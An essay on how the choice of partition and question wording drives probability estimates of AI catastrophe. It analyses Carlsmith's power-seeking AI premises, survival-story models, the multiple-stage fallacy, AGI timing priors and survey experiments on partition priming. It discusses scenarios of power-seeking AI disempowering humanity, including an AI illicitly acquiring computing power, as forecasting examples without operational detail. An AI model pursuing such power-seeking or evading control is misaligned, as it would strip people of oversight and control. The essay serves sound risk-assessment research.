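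In all of these cases the person knows what the alternatives are and that they differ only in ways that don't matter to the result, and she usually knows something about the process that selects one of them. Norton's general condition is that equal probabilities are proper only for someone who knows enough to identify the right partition. The visitor to van Fraassen's factory doesn't know enough. If the foreman tells her that a fair spinner sets the length of each side, she should say 1/2, and if he tells her that it sets the volume, she should say 1/8.

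## How dividing up the future changes the estimate

The foreman could settle the question about the cubes because he knew how the factory made them. Nobody knows that much about the future of AI, so forecasters have to choose a partition themselves. Under the principle of indifference, almost every choice gives a different probability of catastrophe.

### Several answers from the same ignorance

Suppose a forecaster with no evidence about AI divides the future into catastrophe and no catastrophe, and gives each 50%. If she instead lists extinction, permanent disempowerment (people survive but lose control of their future for good) and neither, and gives each a third, her probability of catastrophe rises to 67%. She has no new evidence and has only split catastrophe into two outcomes. Splitting "neither" in two as well would bring the probability back to 50%.

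She might also picture catastrophe as the result of a chain of events. If six events must all happen, and she gives each a probability of one half if the earlier ones have happened, her estimate is 1/64, or about 1.6%. Or she might picture four safeguards, any one of which would save humanity if it worked. If she gives each an even chance of failing if the earlier ones have failed, her estimate is 1/16, or about 6%.

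Another impartial way to treat a chain, besides halving at each step, is to give equal credence to each possible ending. A six-step chain has seven possible endings, because it can stop at any of the six steps or continue to catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe is then 1/7, or about 14%.

Finally, she might think of the chance of catastrophe as an unknown quantity somewhere between one in a million and 1. Her credence should then be the average of the possible chances, just as someone who can't tell whether a bag holds 10% or 50% red balls should be 30% confident of drawing a red one. If she spreads her credence evenly over the whole range, the average is 50%. But she may feel that she doesn't even know the order of magnitude, and so give the same credence to each tenfold range (one in a million to one in 100,000, and so on up to the range from 10% to 100%). That spread is even in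 the logarithm of the chance, and its average is

(1 − 0.000001) ÷ ln(1,000,000) ≈ 7.2%.

The median of her distribution is only 0.1%, so she thinks the true chance is as likely to be below 0.1% as above it. Most of the average comes from the top range, where the chance exceeds 10%. If she moves the lower limit down to one in a billion, the average drops to 4.8% and the median to 0.003%.

Spreading credence over orders of magnitude has the same defect as the wine and water problem. She could just as well say she doesn't know the order of magnitude of the chance of *survival*, and the same calculation would then make survival 7% likely and catastrophe 93%.

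| How she divides the future | What gets equal credence | Credence in catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe or none | The two outcomes | 50% |
| Extinction, disempowerment or neither | The three outcomes | 67% |
| Six steps that must all happen | Yes and no at each step | 1.6% |
| The same six steps | The seven places to end | 14% |
| Four safeguards that must all fail | Success and failure of each | 6% |
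| An unknown chance of catastrophe | Equal stretches of the range | 50% |
| An unknown chance of catastrophe | Each tenfold range | 7% |
| An unknown chance of survival | Each tenfold range | 93% |

A related approach is to count the ways things could go wrong. Growiec and Prettner invoke an "Anna Karenina principle", which holds that there is only one way to specify the right goals for an advanced AI and many ways to specify wrong ones. That is a reasonable basis for expecting the task to be difficult, but it doesn't give a probability of failure unless developers pick goals at random. Most bicycles work, for example, even though there are far more wrong ways to assemble one than right ways.

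### Carlsmith's six premises

Published estimates that use a chain of steps don't assign a probability of one half to every step. The best known is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power against their makers' intentions would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, for example through extinction or permanent loss of control. He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true. The last column below shows the running product of these probabilities.

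| Premise (by 2070) | Credence | All so far |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can afford to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands what power would let it do | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong reasons to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to make than unsafe ones that still look worth using | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
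| This grows until nearly everyone has lost power for good | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith did not intend the result, about 5%, to be precise. When he tried low and high values for the premises, it ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he reports that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. He would also have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises, such as one caused by a system that nobody had strong reasons to build. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

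Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the argument and give their own estimates, which are collected on Carlsmith's page of reviews. The twelve public overall estimates have a median of about 3%, but they range from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation), a factor of almost four million.

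The steps do at least show where such people disagree. On the first premise, about when powerful AI will arrive, Thorstad gave 75% and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who put the overall risk at 65%, gave 77%. But on the difficulty of making safe systems, Thorstad gave 0.1% and Kokotajlo 75%, and on whether the damage would grow into permanent disempowerment, they gave 0.5% and 95%. Multiplied together, their answers to those two premises differ by a factor of about 140,000. Averaging their final estimates would hide their close agreement about timing and their almost complete disagreement about whether people can control powerful AI.

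### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end. They ask how humanity might survive, and find four main ways:

- scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful;
- humanity bans the research that would make it so;
- extremely powerful AI arrives but has goals that keep it from destroying us;
- people reliably detect and disable any system that would.

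Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the probability of destruction is the product of four failure probabilities, each conditional on the earlier failures. "Destroyed" covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices. The estimate covers a few thousand years and includes harm from terrorists using AI as well as from AI with bad goals. This event is much broader than Carlsmith's, so one would expect it to be more probable.

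A pessimist who gives each of the four ways of surviving a 10% chance gets a 66% probability of destruction. Someone who gives each 50% gets 6.25%, and a strong optimist who gives each 90% gets 0.01%. The pessimist and the optimist differ ninefold at each layer, so over four layers their probabilities of destruction differ 6,561-fold. (Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly call this a difference in the chance of survival, which differs only about threefold, 34% against 99.99%.) The results also depend on which layers people trust. One invented character, who has most faith in AI's goals and gives the four layers 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, gets 21.6%.

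The philosophers conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". Suppose the two ways of preventing extremely powerful AI have a combined chance of success of at most 80%. One must then be at least 75% confident that good goals or good oversight would save us if such AI arrived, to keep the risk below 5%. They think that is a lot of confidence, given the problems they find with each layer.

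How much confidence is too much depends on those problems, not on the arithmetic. A reader who thinks companies have every reason to make controllable products may find 75% modest. The estimate also depends on how many layers are counted. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that one could add a fifth layer for "other survival stories". If that layer has an even chance of holding when the other four have failed, the 6.25% falls to about 3%.

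Starting from survival also shifts the burden of explanation. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh observes that debates about AI usually assume humanity will continue and then ask how a catastrophe could happen, whereas this approach has the reader assume destruction and look for ways out. Cappelen and colleagues intend this shift, because they think sceptics too often dismiss stories of disaster as speculative without noticing that their own stories of survival are speculative too. That is a fair point about debate, but who bears the burden of explanation should not affect the credences of people who have the same evidence.

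### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which is the 1/64 calculation again. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied at most a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave Trump 75%.

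*Multiple Stage Fallacy*, an article about this way of arguing, uses Silver's forecast as its main example. It grants that a low probability may have been reasonable in 2015, when most people didn't expect Trump to win. The more likely mistake was to think he would still have no better than even chances after winning four times.

This mistake can make an estimate far too low. Suppose a made-up candidate has a 10% chance of having deep support, in which case he passes each stage 90% of the time. Otherwise he passes each stage 30% of the time. His chance of passing the first stage is 36%, and a forecaster who uses 36% for all six stages gets an overall chance of 0.2%. But a candidate who keeps winning probably has deep support. After four wins, the chance that he has it is 90%, and his chance of passing the fifth stage is 84%. The correct figure for all six stages is 5.4%, about 25 times the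 forecaster's.

Something similar could happen with AI. If power-seeking systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, we would have learned that the world had missed or ignored earlier warnings, and that such systems were harder to control than people had hoped. Both facts would make permanent disempowerment more likely. Carlsmith acknowledges that it is hard to imagine learning such things and to adjust our estimates enough in response.

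Two other errors push the product down. People overlook other possible routes to the same result, and they avoid extreme probabilities. Someone who never assigns a step more than 90% can't give more than about 53% to the conclusion of a six-step argument, or 31% to that of an eleven-step argument, however strong the case for each step. Yudkowsky named this style of reasoning in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. He thinks the method is doomed and nobody should use it.

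The reviews of Carlsmith's report are some evidence that the bias is real. Kokotajlo's credences in the six premises multiply to about 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), Soares used a three-premise version and gave probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He said even this was probably too low because he had not corrected enough for the fallacy.

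Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts, also reviewed the premises. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith reports that their median estimate for the whole argument was 1%, whereas their medians for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%. This gap is harder to interpret, because the product of a group's medians can differ from its median product even when every individual is consistent. Suppose three people give 90% and 10%, 10% and 90%, and 50% and 50% for two steps. The median for each step is 50%, and multiplying these gives 25%, but the median of the three people's own products is 9%.

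Multiplying conditional probabilities is still valid. The probability that A and B are both true is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A, so a forecaster who rejects the product has to say which factor was wrong. Carlsmith also points out that a very short argument, or a direct guess at the conclusion, can hide how many conditions the conclusion depends on. Some events do require many conditions, and bias in one estimation method doesn't show that another is better.

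The opposite error makes an event seem too likely. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how someone who wants an event to seem likely can list many separate ways it could happen, give each slightly too high a probability and add them up. If ten mutually exclusive routes to catastrophe have a 1% chance each, the total is 10%, but if she gives each route 5% because 5% sounds small, the total is 50%. People rarely add up the probabilities. They call the case for catastrophe "disjunctive", meaning that any of several routes would be enough, and let the listener imagine the total.

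Both charges bear on the dispute between Carlsmith and Soares. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* notes that Carlsmith treats catastrophe as requiring six conditions, while Soares treats it as something any of several conditions could cause. The second charge also applies to a long list of ways to survive, except that such a list makes *survival* look too likely. With ten survival stories instead of four, each given a 50% chance of success if the earlier ones fail, the probability of catastrophe would be less than 0.1%.

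### Consistent credences give one answer

A person with coherent conditional credences gets the same total whichever way she sets out the argument. Carlsmith's own figures can be read as a list of ways to survive. There is a 35% chance that developers can't build the relevant systems by 2070. There is a 65% chance that they can, and a 20% chance in that case that nobody has strong reasons to, which adds 13%. Continuing down the list gives

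35% + 13% + 31.2% + 7.3% + 8.1% + 0.3% ≈ 94.9%,

which leaves the same 5.1% for catastrophe. Carlsmith includes a "positive" version like this in an appendix to guard against the effects of framing.

The appendix also has a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product is 4.6%, again about 5%. This is slightly lower than the six-premise result, but it should be slightly higher, because the three-premise version drops the requirement that developers have strong reasons to build the systems and so covers more cases. The discrepancy is tiny compared with Carlsmith's uncertainty, but it shows how a second partition can reveal inconsistencies, small or large, that a single list would not.

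Assigning one half to every premise fails this kind of check because the total depends on how the premises are divided. Six premises can be merged in pairs, so that each of the three new premises is true only if both of the old ones are. A person with a credence of one half in each of the six, given the earlier ones, must have a credence of one quarter in each of the three, and her total is 1/64 either way. Someone who applies indifference to the new list instead assigns one half to each of the three premises and gets 1/8. Merging all six into a single premise gives 1/2.

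She gets a very different estimate if she assumes, as Soares does, that several things must go right for humanity to survive. If there are four of them and she gives each a probability of one half, the probability of survival is 1/16 and that of catastrophe is about 94%. The same rule gave 6% when any one of four safeguards was enough. She can't believe both results, and the rule gives her no reason to prefer one. She has to ask whether any one safeguard is enough or humanity needs all of them, which is a question about AI and politics.

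One half may still be the right credence for a particular step. But holding it commits her to particular credences in every other description of the same events, and many of those credences won't be one half.

### Does total uncertainty mean 50%?

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody can foresee where AI will lead and that society should press ahead with it. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied that radical uncertainty is no reason to expect a good outcome. If astronomers saw an enormous alien ship approaching the Earth, we would not relax just because we had no idea what it would do. Alexander added that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement, such as the nonsense claim that "bloxors are greeblic", should give it a probability of 50%. Anyone who gives another number has to make a specific case for it that goes beyond uncertainty.

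This works well as a reply to "we can't know, so it will be fine", because a credence near zero is a confident opinion, and ignorance can't support it. Alexander did not conclude that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 50%, and doing so would be a mistake.

One problem is that the rule gives a broad claim and a narrower one the same credence, as with Smith's dog and brown dog. Suppose someone claims to be totally uncertain whether AI will kill everyone by 2050, and equally uncertain whether it will do so by 2100. If they give both statements 50%, they imply that the chance of it happening between 2050 and 2100 is zero, a confident prediction that total uncertainty can't justify.

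Restricting the rule to simple statements, as a defender might, would only replace the choice of partition with a choice of vocabulary. In a language with a single word for "brown dog", the narrower claim would be as simple as the broad one.

The other problem is that nobody is totally uncertain about AI. We understand the words in "AI will kill everyone by 2100", unlike the word "greeblic". We know that the statement describes one quite specific future, that people have survived every technology so far, that AI differs from those technologies in ways that could matter, and that developers don't want to die. Some of this knowledge suggests danger and some suggests safety, and people can disagree about how much weight each part deserves. But it would be an extraordinary coincidence if it all cancelled out and left us with exactly the credence we should give a sentence about bloxors.

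### What counts as a trial

Estimates of when advanced AI will arrive raise the same difficulty less obviously. Under Laplace's rule for events that have not happened yet, the probability of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(n + 2). The rule follows from spreading one's prior evenly over every possible chance of success per trial. Suppose a trial is a year of AI research, and the field began in 1956. The rule then gives an implausible 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can match people at any mental task) in the first year. If a trial is a month, the chance for the first year rises to 12/13, or 92%, which is even less plausible.

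Tom Davidson, also then at Open Philanthropy, tried to repair the rule in a 2021 report on "semi-informative priors". The idea is to use a little general knowledge about ambitious research projects while ignoring how impressive current AI systems are. Davidson replaced Laplace's 50% for the first trial with a much lower figure, for which 1 in 300 per year is a typical value. After n failures, the chance on the next trial is then 1/(300 + n), and the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

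m ÷ (299 + n + m).

By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failed years. The chance of AGI in the 16 years to the end of 2036 was therefore 16/379, or about 4%.

But AI research has grown enormously since 1956, and it seems odd to count a year with a handful of researchers the same as a year with many thousands. Davidson therefore also considered trials defined by growth in research effort or in computing power. Suppose, for illustration, that each 1% rise in total research effort is a trial, that effort rose a hundredfold before 2021, and that it doubles by the end of 2036. That gives about 463 failed trials before 2021 and about 70 more trials by the end of 2036. If the first trial again has a 1 in 300 chance of success, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 70/832, or about 8%, so changing only the definition of a trial doubles the estimate.

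Davidson weighed several definitions and starting values and reached an overall figure that was also about 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. The main merit of this approach is that readers can see which assumptions matter and object to them. The choice of trial still needs support from outside the formula, such as evidence that progress in other fields tracks effort more closely than time. A semi-informative prior is also only a starting point. Someone making an estimate in 2026 has a great deal of evidence about what AI systems can do, and that evidence should count for far more than the number of years since 1956.

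### Whether such a probability can be objective

According to a 2026 argument that goes further, unprecedented catastrophes have no "canonical" probability, meaning one that every reasonable scientific framework would roughly agree on given the available evidence. The chance of a giant asteroid strike is canonical, even for a planet that has never suffered one, because observations of ordinary orbits bear directly on it and would lead people with almost any starting opinions to similar estimates.

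In this argument, a framework is like a programming language, in that an idea that takes one line in one language may take a page in another. A standard way to prefer simple hypotheses is to halve a hypothesis's prior for each extra binary digit in its shortest description. Someone who thinks in terms of powerful optimisers with the wrong goals can describe an AI catastrophe briefly but needs a long story to explain why institutions would prevent it. Someone who thinks in terms of institutions needs a long story to explain how the catastrophe would happen.

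Suppose that one hypothesis implies a 90% chance of catastrophe and the other 1%, and that each framework makes its favoured hypothesis ten digits shorter. Each extra digit halves a hypothesis's prior probability, so each framework treats its favoured hypothesis as 1,024 times as likely as the other. The first framework then gives a probability of catastrophe of about 90%, and the second about 1.1%. A theorem limits how far the languages of two such frameworks can differ, because one can always write a translator between them, but the limit may be too loose to help.

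According to the argument, evidence can't correct a bad prior here as it normally would, because both hypotheses predict the same history up to the catastrophe. Each uneventful year then multiplies the odds by about 1, which leaves them almost unchanged. Some events may push people's estimates further apart. If a new model finds thousands of security flaws in software, one side sees a dangerous capability and the other sees a tool for fixing software.

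The natural reply is that ordinary evidence is much richer than a run of years without disaster. People who argue about AI catastrophe make claims about how learning algorithms generalise, how companies behave under competition, whether governments act after accidents and how quickly new technology spreads through an economy. Researchers can already check many of these claims. Ten independent findings that each favour the same hypothesis by a factor of two would together favour it by a factor of 1,024, enough to cancel the difference between the two priors in the example.

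A defender can answer that the amount of data doesn't matter if it doesn't favor either side. Each side can revise its view of algorithms or economics to fit the new facts and keep its prediction about catastrophe. This does happen, but a hypothesis that needs a new exception for every finding gets longer, and by the argument's own standard it should lose credence. The claim that the multiplier is close to 1 is therefore an empirical claim about particular hypotheses, and it looks much too strong for AI as a whole. There is better support for the more modest conclusion that a single precise figure mostly reflects which framework its author uses when the evidence hasn't yet separated the two.

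The second part of the argument is that an existential catastrophe must, by definition, be permanent, and no finite stretch of history can prove that a loss is permanent, because recovery might come later. Anyone applying the definition has to stop at some date and judge whether the loss is permanent. This is a difficulty for Carlsmith's last two premises, but it hardly affects a question such as whether AI will have killed everyone by 2070.

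The proposed remedy is for the two sides to agree in advance on events that would come before a catastrophe, and on whether each event should raise or lower their credences. For example, they might agree that an AI system illicitly acquiring $100 million of computing power on its own would make catastrophe more likely. If one framework predicts such events within a few years and the other doesn't, ordinary updating can bring the two sides' credences closer together long before anyone knows which side was right about catastrophe.

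## How the form of a question moves people's probabilities

When people estimate probabilities, they tend towards giving equal shares to the cases the question brings to mind, though few of them set out to apply the principle of indifference. Psychologists call this partition dependence and have found it in students, professional analysts and gamblers. Survey estimates of AI catastrophe may therefore depend partly on how the question is worded.

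### Equal shares as a starting point

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest that a person who has to assign probabilities to a list of cases starts by treating them all as equally likely. She then adjusts for what she knows about the differences between them, but she doesn't adjust enough. In 2008 Clemen and Canan Ulu expressed this idea as a weighted average in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*. If the list has n cases, and her own knowledge supports a probability of s for one of them, her answer is

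w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × s.

The weight w, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly a respondent's estimate is drawn toward equal probabilities for the listed options. At w = 1 she applies the principle of indifference and ignores what she knows, while at w = 0 the list has no effect on her estimate.

Suppose a commuter's experience supports a 20% chance that his train will be late, and his w is 0.3. If a questionnaire offers two cases, "late" and "on time", his answer for "late" is

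0.3 × 1/2 + 0.7 × 20% = 29%.

Now suppose the questionnaire offers four cases: on time, up to 10 minutes late, 10 to 30 minutes late, and more than 30 minutes late. Lateness takes up three of the four, so his answers for it add up to

0.3 × 3/4 + 0.7 × 20% = 36.5%.

If the designer had split punctual arrivals into three cases and left lateness as one, the total for lateness would have been 21.5%, even though nothing known about the train had changed.

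The pull distorts estimates of rare events most. If his experience supported a 0.1% chance of a derailment and his w were only 0.1, he would still answer 5.1% to a question with two cases, which is about fifty times too high. Asking more people doesn't reduce the pull. If everyone has the same w and sees the same list, the average answer is w/n plus (1 − w) times the average probability their knowledge supports, however many people answer.

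Fox and Clemen ran five studies and found the bias both for separate events and for continuous quantities. It was weaker when people knew more about the subject, but even top experts in decision analysis, whose work includes eliciting probabilities from other people, showed it. AI researchers' knowledge of AI should help them with questions about next year's systems, but it's less clear whether it helps as much with a catastrophe that nobody has observed.

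The bias also helps explain an older finding about fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways a machine can fail. In the 1970s Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues found that when they removed some causes from such a diagram, people did not move nearly enough probability to the branch for "all other problems". Proposed explanations were that people forget causes they can't see, are unsure what each branch covers, or assume the designer listed the branches for a reason. Fox and Clemen argue that these explanations can't fully account for partition dependence. Forgetting still seems likely to add to it in practice, particularly when a list of possible AI disasters ends with a single line for everything else.

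The formula also suggests a partial remedy. Subtracting one answer from another cancels the equal-share term if both contain the same amount of it. Suppose someone's knowledge supports a 20% chance of some event by 2040, 40% by 2060 and 60% by 2080. If she is asked yes-or-no questions and her w is 0.3, she answers 29%, 43% and 57%. All three answers are wrong, but they are 14 points apart, so they correctly imply that the event is as likely to happen between 2040 and 2060 as between 2060 and 2080. Clemen and Ulu report preliminary evidence that a method based on this kind of additivity reduces the bias. The method is more useful for comparing periods than for estimating the event's overall probability, which is what people usually want from a P(doom).

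### The hottest day of the week

The best-known experiments change only the grammar of a question. In 2003 Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the following week, and others for the probability that the week's hottest day would be Sunday. Both questions describe the same event, but the first wording suggests two cases (Sunday is hotter or it isn't) and the second suggests seven, one for each day.

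Across three such questions put to 94 people, one half made up 19% of answers to the two-case wording and 8% of answers to the other wording. Equal shares of the longer list, such as one seventh for Sunday, made up 19% and 49% respectively.

To check whether wording that mentions a whole class of events simply makes people give lower numbers, Fox and Rottenstreich asked 42 people how likely the week's warmest day was to be a weekday. The seven-day list implies 5/7, or 71%, which is higher than one half. The average answer rose as expected, from 61% with the two-case wording to 72% with the class wording.

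The effect also appeared when people had some relevant information. In another study, 73 people read part of a recommendation letter that described K.T., a job applicant, as cheerful, bright and hardworking but somewhat set in her ways. The company planned to hire 10 of its 100 applicants. The median estimate of her chance of an offer was 40% when the wording suggested two cases, an offer or no offer, and 23% when it brought the other applicants to mind.

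These studies used small samples of students. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated most of them with 603 American adults recruited online, after reviewers had approved the plan. They randomly assigned each participant one style of wording throughout. For each wording, the table shows the equal share it suggests and the median answer participants gave.

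| Event | Two-case wording: equal share | Median answer | Longer-list wording: equal share | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 50% | 24% | 14% | 15% |
| Michigan wins a lacrosse title (seven teams) | 50% | 20% | 14% | 15% |
| IBM's shares rise most of 30 companies' | 50% | 10% | 3% | 5% |
| The warmest day is a weekday | 50% | 60% | 71% | 71% |
| K.T. gets a job offer | 50% | 70% | 10% | 50% |

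Every pair of medians differs in the predicted direction, though the difference for IBM could easily be chance. Ding and Feldman compared eleven measures of the effect with the original results and classed one as consistent, seven as smaller and three as showing no effect. One of the seven, based on the average answers about lacrosse, is not clearly different from zero either. So the effect is real but smaller than reported in 2003.

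If the weighted average is roughly right, the gaps between the average answers give a rough value for w. It is about 0.47 for the weekday question, 0.31 for K.T., 0.15 for Sunday, and under 0.1 for lacrosse and IBM. These values are probably too low, because many people ignored the suggested partition. A third of those who saw the two-case wording about Sunday still answered close to one seventh. This is easy to do because a week plainly has seven days, but a question about AI catastrophe has no such obvious list of cases.

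Not every result replicated. Fox and Rottenstreich offered people a choice between a sure $10 and a gamble that paid $50 if one particular company's shares rose the most of the 30. With the two-case wording, 23% took the gamble, against 11% with the other. In the replication the figures were 21% and 24%, a small difference in the opposite direction. Ding and Feldman suggest that financial questions may work differently. Another possible explanation is that some participants in the original study actually received what they chose, while nobody in the replication did. Question order may also have mattered. Among participants who saw the IBM probability question first, the average answers under the two wordings were 22% and 14%, but the gap disappeared among those who had already answered other questions. Ding and Feldman judged that order probably made little difference overall.

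### Bets and ranges

Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013), in *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, found signs of the bias in all four sets of markets they examined, even though a trader who notices an overpriced claim can profit by selling it, which might be expected to remove the bias.

Caltech's news article *Psychology Influences Markets* describes how volunteers traded claims on the 2006 basketball playoffs. One group could bet separately on the Miami Heat winning 4 to 7 games or 8 to 11. Another group could bet only on the combined range, 4 to 11. The first group's two prices should have added up to about the second group's single price, but their total was higher.

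Sonnemann and colleagues also examined 153 markets in which traders bet on the values of economic statistics, and records of 6.3 million racehorse starts. Bettors tend to overrate horses that are unlikely to win, and they did so more when fewer horses were running. The weighted average gives the same pattern. For a horse with a true chance of 5% and a w of 0.1, the estimate is 6.5% in a field of five and 5.4% in a field of eleven. Sonnemann and colleagues accept that a specialised theory might explain any one of their results, but they know of none that explains all four. On this evidence, a market on when AI will reach some milestone would probably overprice early dates if it offered five ranges before 2040 and only one after.

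The wording of a question also shifts people's answers when they can give a range. Smithson and Segale found this in two studies that asked for a lower and an upper probability, reported in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* (2009). But when the wording suggested a partition that conflicted with the correct one, some people widened their range to include the answers from both. That seems a sensible response to not knowing which partition to use, and people can't give it when they are asked for a single number.

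### When "50%" means "I don't know"

Some people who answer "50%" may not be giving a probability. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin noted in 1999 that surprisingly many survey respondents give exactly this answer. They argued that many of these respondents are using the everyday phrase "fifty-fifty", which can mean that one has no idea.

In Ding and Feldman's study, about 8% of people gave IBM a 45% to 55% chance of beating the other 29 companies, even when the question's wording brought all the companies to mind. A pull towards equal shares can't explain these answers, because an equal share was about 3%. Some of these people may have been careless or unusually fond of IBM, but it is natural to read an answer near 50% as "no idea".

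This differs from partition dependence, in which the list distorted a probability the commuter already had in mind. A person who says "fifty-fifty" in this sense has no probability to distort, but treating the answer as a credence can still badly skew an average. Suppose 25 of 100 people say 50% to mean that they don't know how likely an AI catastrophe is, and the other 75 give answers that average 4%. The overall average is 15.5%, and most of it comes from people who have expressed no opinion about the risk. The median is much less sensitive to these answers.

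An analyst can't just discard these answers, because some people do mean 50%. Irving, for example, gives reasons for his. The analyst could usually tell which people mean it by asking whether they think the two outcomes are about equally likely or are just unsure.

### Five per cent or one in 15 million

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and surveys, found the largest known effect of this kind on estimates of AI risk. In 2023 it published a survey of 912 college graduates alongside the results of a tournament. The graduates' median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, and their median for extinction caused by AI was 2%.

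The institute then surveyed people from the same sample again, using a different form of question. It showed them ten example probabilities, including a 1 in 2 chance that a coin lands tails, a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning over a lifetime, and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes president of the United States. It asked them to state the risk as "1 in X" by filling in X.

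| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The median respondent thus went from giving extinction a 1-in-20 chance to thinking it less likely than a given baby growing up to be president. It is hard to treat either figure as what the public believes. The ratio of AI risk to total risk changed much less, with the median for AI at 40% of the median for all causes in the first version and 50% in the second. The median for one cause need not be a true share of the median for all causes, but the comparison suggests that people had some view about how AI ranks among the dangers and hardly any about the absolute size of the risk.

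Partition dependence can't explain the difference between the two figures, because both versions asked about the same two cases, extinction and no extinction. The weighted average can produce the first figure, since someone whose knowledge supports 1 in 15 million, and whose w is 0.1, would answer 5% to a yes-or-no question. But the same pull toward 50% should have raised answers to the second version to 5% as well.

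One possible explanation is the scale. People who write percentages mostly use whole numbers, so someone who wants to say "possible but very unlikely" will probably write 1% or 2%. To express 1 in 15 million, she would have to write 0.0000067%. In the "1 in X" format, a million is as easy to write as a hundred, and "one in a million" is a familiar phrase. Another possible explanation is anchoring, the tendency to give answers close to numbers one has just seen. The lightning and president examples both point towards very small probabilities. There may also be a kind of partition effect, if "1 in X" leads people to picture one ticket among a vast number of equally likely tickets.

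The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so its results can't separate the two effects. A better experiment would have four groups. Two would answer in percentages and two in the form "1 in X". In each pair, one group would see rare examples such as lightning and the other would see ordinary ones such as dice. If the examples caused most of the change, people who saw the rare ones would give lower probabilities in both formats.

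The institute did not put the second version to the experts and superforecasters in its tournament. One of its employees, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on them, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller than the one on the public's estimates of AI extinction would change an estimate by a factor of 600, far more than most experts disagree by. Until somebody runs the test, we should conclude that the public's figures carry almost no information about the size of the risk and that the experts' figures may have a similar problem to an unknown degree.

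### Every task and every occupation

Wording does strongly affect experts' answers when the question is about timing. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. It asked some, chosen at random, when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked the rest when machines would be able to do this for every *occupation*. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

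The forecasts put full automation of occupations 69 years after machines can do every task. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, that order is impossible, because machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Each researcher answered only one of the questions, so no individual gave contradictory answers. But large random samples from the same group should give similar answers, and the AI Impacts team could not explain why these didn't.

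One possible cause is what the respondents had just been thinking about. Before the question on all occupations, they considered several particular ones, including truck driver and surgeon, and had to name one that they expected to be among the last that machines could take over. They may naturally have kept that hard case in mind when answering the next question. Respondents asked about "every task" had no such example in front of them, and may have thought about AI's general progress instead.

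The result may also reflect a real difference between the questions, since an occupation may involve more than its tasks, such as taking responsibility when something goes wrong or deciding which task needs doing. One of the institute's researchers has said that people can reasonably dispute whether automating all tasks is the same as automating all occupations. But both questions were about what machines could do, regardless of whether employers or customers would accept them, which removes some of the obvious differences. The remaining differences seem very unlikely to explain a gap of seven decades.

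The choice between these questions affects estimates of catastrophe that depend on when powerful AI arrives. Carlsmith's first premise, for example, has a deadline of 2070. A similar premise would get a probability above 50% based on the answers about tasks, and below 50% based on the answers about occupations. Averaging 2047 and 2116 gives 2081 or 2082, but that doesn't answer either question.

### Three scenarios for 2030

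*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports the first results of a regular survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asks more than 300 experts for forecasts about AI. One question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked the experts to predict what share of the panel would then choose each as the best match to reality. The institute first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. In November 2025 critics raised separate objections about the choice of scenarios and what the 23% meant.

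The slow scenario is already ambitious. It has AI handling about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes making coffee and loading the dishwasher. The experts had no slower option to choose. A list like this could make substantial progress look like the minimum to expect, and someone who starts by dividing her probability equally among the three scenarios would put two thirds of it on even faster progress.

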